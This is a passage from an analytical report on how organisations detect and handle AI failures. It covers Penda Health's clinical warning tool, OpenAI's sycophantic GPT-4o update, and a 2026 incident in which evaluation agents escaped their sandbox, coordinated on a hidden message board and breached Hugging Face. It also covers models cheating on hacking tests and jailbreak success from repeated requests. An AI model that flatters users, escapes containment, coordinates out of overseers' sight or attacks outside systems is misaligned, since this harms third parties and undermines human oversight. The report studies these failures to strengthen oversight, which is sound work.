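It is harder to say why clinicians responded more. By March the tool was faster, its warnings suited the clinics better, and clinicians had used it for a month. All of this could have reduced the left-in-red rate without any coaching. In the two published accounts, Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to both the tool's improved reliability and active deployment, while OpenAI credits active deployment alone.

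The error ratings are inconclusive. The benefit was larger in the main period for three of the four types of error, but slightly smaller for investigations. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could explain the change between periods in diagnosis, treatment and investigations. The change in history-taking is borderline.

Penda could have separated the causes by finishing the software first and then starting the coaching in a few randomly chosen clinics at a time. If the left-in-red rate had fallen in each clinic soon after its coaching began, the coaching would have been the likely cause. The study gives good evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker evidence for any one part of it.

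### The randomised trial of 2026

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, appeared in 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

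The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

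The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

Six Kenyan family doctors rated the records in a sample of 2,000 visits. They judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI group, as the first study had found.

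This result complicates the case for coaching, because the trial added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool. The first study's induction period also had no active coaching, and the tool's effect on treatment errors then was too small to distinguish from chance. The software repairs may explain the difference, or clinicians may still have been benefiting from the spring coaching, since the trial began four days after the first study ended. Some clinicians in the control group had probably also used the tool until then, which would make its effect look smaller.

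Nobody has shown that the lower left-in-red rate lasted. The active phase covered only seven weeks, and the trial did not report the rate. Doctors did review 1,000 red warnings from the trial and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Staff may partly return to their earlier habits. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. Rasmussen would have expected a long queue to make staff more likely to click past the warnings once managers stopped asking about them. The tool may now slow visits less, however, since the median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

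### Unresolved warnings as a drift indicator

The left-in-red rate is a better indicator than many that are easier to collect. The acceptance rate for coding agents' requests, for example, shows how often people click "yes" but not whether they should have. The left-in-red rate shows how often the tool still found a serious problem after the clinician had a chance to fix it. A rise would prompt managers to investigate before anyone reported harm.

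It is useful only if red warnings point to real problems. Korom and colleagues tested this by comparing the tool's final colour on each topic with the doctors' ratings:

| Topic | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

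The colours track the doctors' judgements for history-taking, diagnosis and treatment, but are no use to managers for assessing investigations. Green is also weak reassurance, because the doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. A clinician who took the tick as approval would risk automation bias.

Having no unresolved warnings is not necessarily the best result, since some warnings are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In the trial, reviewers judged 4.2% of the red warnings they examined to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Staff who know that managers rank them by unresolved warnings have a reason to follow a wrong one, or to reword the record until the warning is no longer red.

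Clinicians sometimes followed bad advice from the older, button-operated version. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of its responses from 2024, and the doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful recommendations, but on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Some of the harmful responses endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made, so the 58% may overstate how readily clinicians adopted bad advice. The follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

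Penda's own audit of the same version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. If 7.8% of the responses in that audit had been harmful by the same standard, its reviewers would almost certainly have found at least one. The two reviews must have used different standards or sampled different kinds of response. An organisation that relies on its own staff to confirm that warnings are sound should therefore have outsiders check a sample too.

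Those checks should include warnings that clinicians followed as well as ones they left in red. As with audits of scribes, a new model or a revised instruction can change the figures by itself. Running the old and new versions on the same stored records would show how much of a change comes from the software.

Clinicians at Penda left warnings unresolved from the start, so the case was not one of drift, at least at first. It could have become normalisation of deviance if managers had seen the rate of unresolved warnings, noticed that few patients complained and accepted the rate. Instead they treated it as a fault in the deployment and looked for causes in the software and the working routine as well as in the clinicians.

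The hospital with the discharge-letter tool could do something similar. If its software warned doctors that a patient's record had changed since the draft, the hospital could count the letters that doctors signed without updating them. It could then ask a few of those doctors why before deciding whether to retrain them or fix the warning.

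## Missed warnings inside AI developers

Penda could see which warnings its clinicians had left unresolved, and its managers asked why. AI developers also receive warnings about their models, from staff who try them out and from software that monitors for unusual activity. Outsiders rarely learn how a developer handled such a warning unless it publishes a *post-mortem*, its own explanation of a failure. OpenAI has published post-mortems on a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and on a security incident in July 2026.

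### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see that the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

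OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to training that relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), also covered the decision to launch and disclosed that some expert testers had been uneasy.

| Check before the launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results were generally good, but no test measured sycophancy. |
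| Safety tests | They dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide. |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it. |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. |

According to OpenAI's account, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it then judged the result in the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. This weakened the test, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a model that had learned to flatter would therefore also tend to do well.

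OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the trial users had liked the model, and it later described this as "the wrong call". The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and its account does not record how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, managers could have learned little from their doubts about this one.

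A week after the launch, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The best evidence that OpenAI had carried out these plans would be a later update that it held back on testers' advice despite good figures.

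### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

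The table combines that account with the longer technical report that OpenAI published alongside it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service. Agents go on to use the service as a message board. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees instances of forbidden internet access. |
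| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that someone has taken administrator-level control of the service. They take it offline and begin repairs. |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents have internet access and a message board again. |
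| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them to the break-in. |

#### Early signals that did not reach the decision-makers

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the outage response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. This closely parallels Vaughan's *structural secrecy*, in which information loses its force as it moves up an organisation. But OpenAI has not described how the information was handled, so it may have lost force as it was passed up, or the first team may never have passed it on.

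OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its two documents, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how serious this was. According to the shorter one, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while according to the technical report they "could have".

#### Evaluations that resumed after a partial fix

Between 5 and 7 July, responders closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. They treated the event as a security fault. The agents still tended to look for a way out and to pool their work, and were doing both again within a day or so of the restart.

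OpenAI's staff gave no stop command in June and gave the restart command too early in July. Both are unsafe control actions in the terms of STPA, the hazard analysis that other researchers applied to coding agents. A company can prevent early restarts by requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour, as well as repair the damage, before a run resumes.

#### Customer protections missing from internal tests

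Customers use OpenAI's models with several protections, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. The evaluations ran without these protections. OpenAI had left some out deliberately, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers would hide what a model can do.

This reason does not apply to OpenAI's *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of trouble. They could have alerted staff without affecting the test results. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

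According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the run continue.

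OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses that problem more directly. The company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June run, which continued by default, would have stopped by default under this rule if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The company also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

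#### How far to trust OpenAI's account

The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. No outside group carried out a comparable investigation of the decisions made by OpenAI's staff. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals, and its report gives no reason for the advice on 27 June.

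### What Lemieux and Abouzeid found in the record

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 incidents involving AI agents with theories from criminology and safety science. It calls the weeks between the first note in May and the outage in July an *incubation period*, the sociologist Barry Turner's term for a time when warnings accumulate and nobody recognises what they mean.

Their analysis also shows that Hugging Face, like OpenAI, failed to escalate. Its security software correctly connected the first signs of the attack but rated the alert too low to call out the on-call team. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving staff the authority to stop work within a time limit, setting rules for escalating weak signals, and protecting evaluations as well as products. They also want independent investigations of serious incidents.

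Anthropic also missed warning signs. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise its disclosures about four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not flagged this kind of behaviour, and its first search of the transcripts found only three of the four incidents.

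In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. A company's first post-mortem may therefore describe the events accurately but misidentify their cause. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update was similarly incomplete.

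These sources cannot show how common missed warnings are. Lemieux and Abouzeid could only study incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, and they had no comparison cases in which a warning led staff to stop a run in time.

### The argument that AI developers are normalising deviance

Barkett and colleagues believe that such failures have a common origin. They argue that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded earlier disasters, and that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure. They base this argument on four mechanisms, illustrated with three historical cases.

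| Mechanism | How it works | Historical case | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. | Challenger | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. | Challenger | Good test results and earlier releases that caused no catastrophe |
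| Structural secrecy | Information about danger does not reach the people who could act on it. | Three Mile Island | Safety staff, product staff and leaders who work in separate settings |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee. | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began with a valve that stuck open. Operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, and during the accident the instruments were too confusing for them to tell what was happening inside the reactor.

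In the Boeing case, flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The software started as a minor system, and Boeing gradually gave it more authority while letting it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to disaster.

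#### How well the two OpenAI episodes fit

Structural secrecy fits the July incident best, since responders knew about the message board and their leaders did not. The GPT-4o launch fits part of the description of production pressure, because the testers who had doubts could offer only an impression against a set of good results. OpenAI does not attribute either episode to a deadline or a competitor. That omission is weak evidence that pressure played no part, because a company explaining its own failure might prefer not to mention it.

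The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite the July incident, but it shows only that OpenAI's containment failed. To show false assurance, they would need evidence that staff left out the monitors or let the June run continue because earlier evaluations had caused no harm.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies. Both are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues add that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

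#### Whether the July incident shows repeated acceptance

Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious and treat normalisation of deviance as a hypothesis. One episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance, and the public record contains no decision history long enough to test the hypothesis.

Their conclusion is sound, although "one episode" understates what happened at OpenAI. The standard was that the agents should not reach the internet or one another, and staff noticed departures from it in late May and again on 27 June. But staff are not shown to have accepted these departures because nothing bad had happened. The advice to let the run continue comes closest to that, but the staff who gave it may have thought the agents were contained, or may not have known about the observation in May. Because the reason for the advice is unknown, "failure to escalate" is a better description.

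The missing monitors are also a poor example of normalisation. They were a missing check, because OpenAI had required strong protections for customers' use of its models, but there is no evidence that it had ever required the same for evaluations.

### Testing whether policies follow safety information or competitors

Barkett and colleagues propose a way for future research to tell whether an AI company is learning or normalising deviance. AI companies publish safety policies that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. A researcher could collect every revision, record whether it made the policy stricter or looser, and compare its date with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if it is normalising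 deviance.

Timing alone would be a poor guide to whether a company made a revision in response to a competitor, because so much happens in the industry. Suppose competitors release 12 important models a year at regular intervals, and a researcher counts any revision in the two weeks after a release as a response. Those periods cover 168 days, or 46% of the year, so the researcher would count nearly half of all revisions as responses even if the company chose its dates at random. The researcher would have to compare the observed share with that 46%, and have someone who does not know the dates judge whether each revision is stricter or looser.

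Competition can also make policies stricter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues this in an essay on slowing AI development. When job candidates choose a company because of a safety practice, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports, its rivals become much more interested in adopting that practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the possibility means that a revision's direction matters as much as its timing:

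| | The policy becomes stricter | The policy becomes looser |
|---|---|---|
| After new safety information | The company has probably learned something. | The company may have learned that a rule was unnecessary, if its evidence is good. |
| After a competitor's move | The company may be competing to look safer. | Commercial pressure is the likely reason. |

Even the last combination is not quite normalisation of deviance, in which a company would argue that a rule was safe to drop because nothing had gone wrong. A company that drops a rule because a rival has dropped it is giving way to pressure.

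By this test, OpenAI's changes after both episodes count as learning, since it tightened its procedures in response to new information about safety. But an organisation can learn from a failure it had allowed to build up for years, so the changes don't show how sound its decisions were before each failure.

The test would also miss most of what mattered in the two episodes, because neither the launch of the GPT-4o update nor the advice on 27 June involved revising a published policy. Staff can come to accept more risk in everyday decisions without any change to the policy.

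### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

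The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the working norms of the time. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

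They also fear that OpenAI will retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI told reporters that it has not abandoned the commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The published facts do not show who is right. It would help to know which written rule the three researchers broke, when OpenAI introduced it, and whether colleagues had shared similar material without punishment. If the rule was clear and OpenAI applied it to everyone, the dismissals reveal little about its attitude to safety. If the researchers did what others had done openly, OpenAI has restricted one of the few ways outsiders learned about the July incident.

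In both versions, OpenAI punished an alleged departure instead of accepting it, so neither is an example of normalised deviance. The dismissals are more relevant to structural secrecy and independent oversight, because staff who are unsure what they may share with an outside evaluator will probably share less, whatever OpenAI intended.

### Anthropic's training delay

The best recent evidence against the argument comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the files that contain the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he adds that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

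A company's choice to wait six weeks when nothing had gone wrong suggests that companies do not always give in to production pressure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay matters less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues.

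These estimates measure different things. The forecasters estimate how much time the world gains, and their answer suggests that it gains little. Barkett and colleagues' argument is about what a company will give up for safety, so what Anthropic loses matters more to it. OpenAI has accepted a similar loss. Its largest planned training run of one type was still on hold in late August, although that hold followed a serious incident.

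The delay is still one decision, which Amodei announced while proposing new legislation and presenting Anthropic as an example. It shows that a leading developer can resist commercial pressure at least once, but not how Anthropic's staff respond to an ambiguous alert on an ordinary day, which is where OpenAI went wrong in the July incident.

Evaluators working inside AI companies could check whether staff increasingly let an agent's run continue after an alert because earlier alerts had turned out to be harmless. Lemieux and Abouzeid could not find evidence of such repeated acceptance in public documents. An evaluator with inside access could examine every alert about an agent's behaviour over a year and record whether staff stopped the run, who decided, and what reason they gave at the time. Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants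 the law to require all leading developers to do the same.

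## What the cases share, and what red-teaming would have found

In five of the seven cases, a red team testing the model could have found part of the problem, but not the part that came from how people used or responded to the system.

| Case | Failure or risk | Where it lay | Method that revealed it | Access needed | Could a red team testing the model have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's pilot | Each application did worst in a different kind of test | In the fit between application and users | Scripts, attacks and field tests | Working applications and volunteers | Partly. NIST's red-teamers broke guardrails, but an attacker could overlook an unhelpful answer. |
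| Coding agents in an AI company | Late stop commands, and tasks with no clear owner | Between the safety team, engineers and managers | Hazard analysis | Public documents | No |
| Supervision of coding agents | Users approve almost every request or switch approval off | In users' settings and teams' review rules | Usage logs and planted commands | The vendor's data | Partly. It could get an agent to run a destructive command, but not learn whether a user would stop it. |
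| West Midlands Police | An invented football match reached an advisory group as fact | Between the report's author, intelligence staff and senior officers | Official inquiry | Internal documents and interviews | Partly. It could show that Copilot invents facts, but not that the force would fail to check them. |
| AI scribes | Clinicians may sign fluent notes that contain errors | At the signature | Audits and interviews | Consultations, notes and clinicians | Partly. It could find errors in notes, but not learn whether clinicians correct them. |
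| Penda Health | Clinicians left serious warnings unresolved | In the clinics' routines, the software and managers' follow-up | Records of warnings, with a comparison group | Patient records and staff | No |
| OpenAI | Early warnings did not lead staff to stop | Between those who saw the warnings and those who decided | The company's post-mortems | Internal records, which outsiders see only in part | Partly. It could find a model that flatters users or escapes a test, but not predict what managers would do about it. |

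### Unmeasured checks, growing volume and unaware leaders

Organisations often justified a deployment by saying a person would check the output, without knowing how many errors that person caught. British regulators rely on clinicians to correct AI scribes' notes, but there is no good figure for how many errors clinicians miss. The checks that organisations did measure were probably weaker than their designers had hoped. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and Penda's clinicians who saw warnings at first left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues who could not see them.

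The evidence that AI output outgrows the capacity to review it is strongest for coding agents, because they produce changes faster than people can read them. The evidence is weaker in the other cases, since clinicians with scribes saw only half a patient more per week and West Midlands Police had a single report of eight or nine pages to check. More reviewers would not have helped the police, because some of the report's contents never reached the staff responsible for validating them. An assessor should find out whether reviewers are overloaded or bypassed before recommending more reviewers.

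Leaders also misunderstood how their staff were using AI. The chief constable told MPs that his force did not use it. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, or did not understand why it mattered. In the English Midlands, many clinicians had started using AI scribes informally before the official pilot began. An assessor who interviews only managers could miss all of this, so it is better to ask staff as well, and to assure them that they will not get into trouble for answering honestly.

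### Where the cases differ

Some checks may have weakened over time, but others never worked. Replit had no technical barrier enforcing the change freeze, and Penda's clinicians left warnings unresolved from the first weeks. A drift indicator would not have revealed either problem, because it detects only change and these checks were ineffective from the start. An organisation therefore needs to measure how well a check works at the start, then monitor it for changes.

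Penda is the clearest case of staff practice improving. Its managers could see the improvement because they had a figure to track and a comparison group. Replit, Amazon and OpenAI also made changes, but only after something went wrong, and they have published less about whether those changes worked.

The cases also differ in how much it would have helped to test the model better. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A good one would have given the uneasy testers some evidence and might have stopped the launch. At Penda, no test of the model alone could have revealed that clinicians were writing up visits after the patient had collected the medicines.

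### What red-teaming does well

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used red for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted red-teaming, and AI developers took it from them.

A red team needs only one successful attack to prove that a weakness exists, and it can discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. It can do this before release, when no customer is at risk, and developers can repeat the attack after a repair to see if it still works.

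Red teams and other adversarial testers report their results in several ways, the simplest being a written account of an attack that worked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also counts how many steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a company network, which shows progress that a pass or fail result would hide. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one such attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

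*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none at the top level. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels do not closely match what is difficult for it.

### When attack success rates can be compared

The most common figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge, either a person or another model, counts as successful. Companies and researchers use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often cannot support such claims. They set out two conditions under which a comparison is sound.

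#### The rates must measure the same thing

The first condition is *conceptual coherence*. Chouldechova and colleagues liken violating it to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

Suppose two suppliers offer the housing office the same tool under different names. Each supplier's testers have 100 goals, such as getting the tool to reveal a tenant's debts, and any single attempt has a 2% chance of working. One team tries each goal once and reports a success rate of about 2%. The other tries each goal 50 times and counts the goal as met if any attempt works. The chance of at least one success is

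1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *p* is the chance that one attempt works and *k* is the number of attempts. Here it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The second product looks 32 times worse, although the two are identical.

Published research contains a similar mismatch. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the rival had one. With 392 independent chances, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

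They also tested repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers highly varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer complied. Another study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the best attack method may have achieved little more than repetition. The model is old, but repeating a request can raise the chance of getting a harmful answer from any system that gives varying answers.

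The same arithmetic applies to the attacks that Anthropic commissioned on coding agents. A success rate of 5.83% in 720 attempts means 42 succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. In practice some attacks may work repeatedly and others never, so the true figure could be much lower. No attack on the Claude models succeeded, but zero successes in 720 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

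#### The measurement must be valid

The second condition is *measurement validity*, meaning that the test measures what the testers say it does. It can fail if the requests are not really harmful. One widely cited set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

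A judge can also make more mistakes with one system than with another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems really succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time for both, but the reported rates differ. For 100 attacks on each system, the numbers work out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 50 | 50 |
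| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System A looks safer only because the judge misses more successful attacks on it and counts fewer failed ones as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system. The audit of AI scribes had a related problem, since changing the reviewer's instructions altered the error rate far more than any likely change in the notes would.

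Models can also mislead a judge by cheating. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. A judge that checks only whether the model reached the goal could count a cheat as a real success.

These objections apply to people who compare rates. But a housing office that discovers one way to get the system to reveal a tenant's debts can ask the supplier to fix it without knowing how often the method works.

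### Red-teaming the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has become too narrow. They say it began as a way to question plans and assumptions, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in finished models. They propose that red teams examine a system throughout its life, in seven stages. The table gives an example question for each stage.

| Stage | Example of a question |
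|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI at all? |
| Design | Could users come to rely on the system too much? |
| Data | Which people or unusual cases are missing? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with outside software that the system uses? |
| Deployment | What happens if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Have false alarms taught staff to ignore alerts? |
| Retirement | Will people carry mistaken assumptions over to the replacement? |

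They still want specialists to attack the model. They recommend that the two groups exchange findings, so that a discovery about the model prompts another look at the deployment and knowledge of the workplace guides the next attacks. They also recommend combining red-teaming with ordinary testing, considering risks that arise when components interact, sharing reports of flaws with others who use the same technology, and watching for changes in behaviour after launch.

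A wider red team could have found some of the organisational failures in the seven cases. With senior officers' permission, for example, testers could have slipped a false claim into West Midlands Police's research for a practice report and followed it to see whether anyone removed it. Security firms run similar exercises when they send staff fake emails to see who hands over a password. Such an exercise would show that a check had failed, but the testers would need to interview staff to learn why.

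Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework as a whole. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would require organisational changes and new tools, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. The term "red-teaming" could also be stretched until it covers every kind of safety work. Red-teamers acting as attackers add most where somebody has a reason to exploit a weakness. A team that asks whether false alarms have worn staff down is doing much the same job as a human factors researcher, who may be better trained for it.

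### Red-teamers' values and working conditions

A red team can find only what its members think to look for and recognise as harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares the practice with the early years of content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated harm to women and minorities. AI companies rarely explain how they decide what their red teams should look for.

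Working conditions affect the results too. A company's employees usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find. Outside experts may receive credits or prestige instead of money. Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot, and more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models at a hacking conference in 2023. These groups differ in what they know and how freely they can complain, so they are likely to report different problems.

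Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. They may have to imagine themselves as a trafficker or a racist and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of *moral injury*, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. They criticise event organisers who judged an exercise safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, since people may need help without asking for it.

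Their essay reports no new study, and much of its evidence about psychological harm comes from content moderators. Direct evidence on red-teamers was scarce when they wrote. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal with some of the same authors, found that few if any researchers in their field had studied red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid it.

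An organisation that buys an AI tool should ask the supplier who red-teamed it, in which languages, and what they counted as harm. A report of no problems from English-speaking engineers would be weak evidence that the tool is safe for a housing office whose tenants write in Polish or Urdu.

Testing organisations can have organisational failures too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine test of hacking abilities had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI's July incident also began in a test of hacking abilities. A dangerous test is also a deployment, and its staff have to notice trouble and stop the run.

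### What studies of deployments miss

Suppose a tool does something disastrous in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary sessions. A field test with 1,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of including such a case, whereas a red team looks directly for what triggers the failure. An attacker who learns the trigger can cause the failure at will, so a failure that is rare in the logs could become common.

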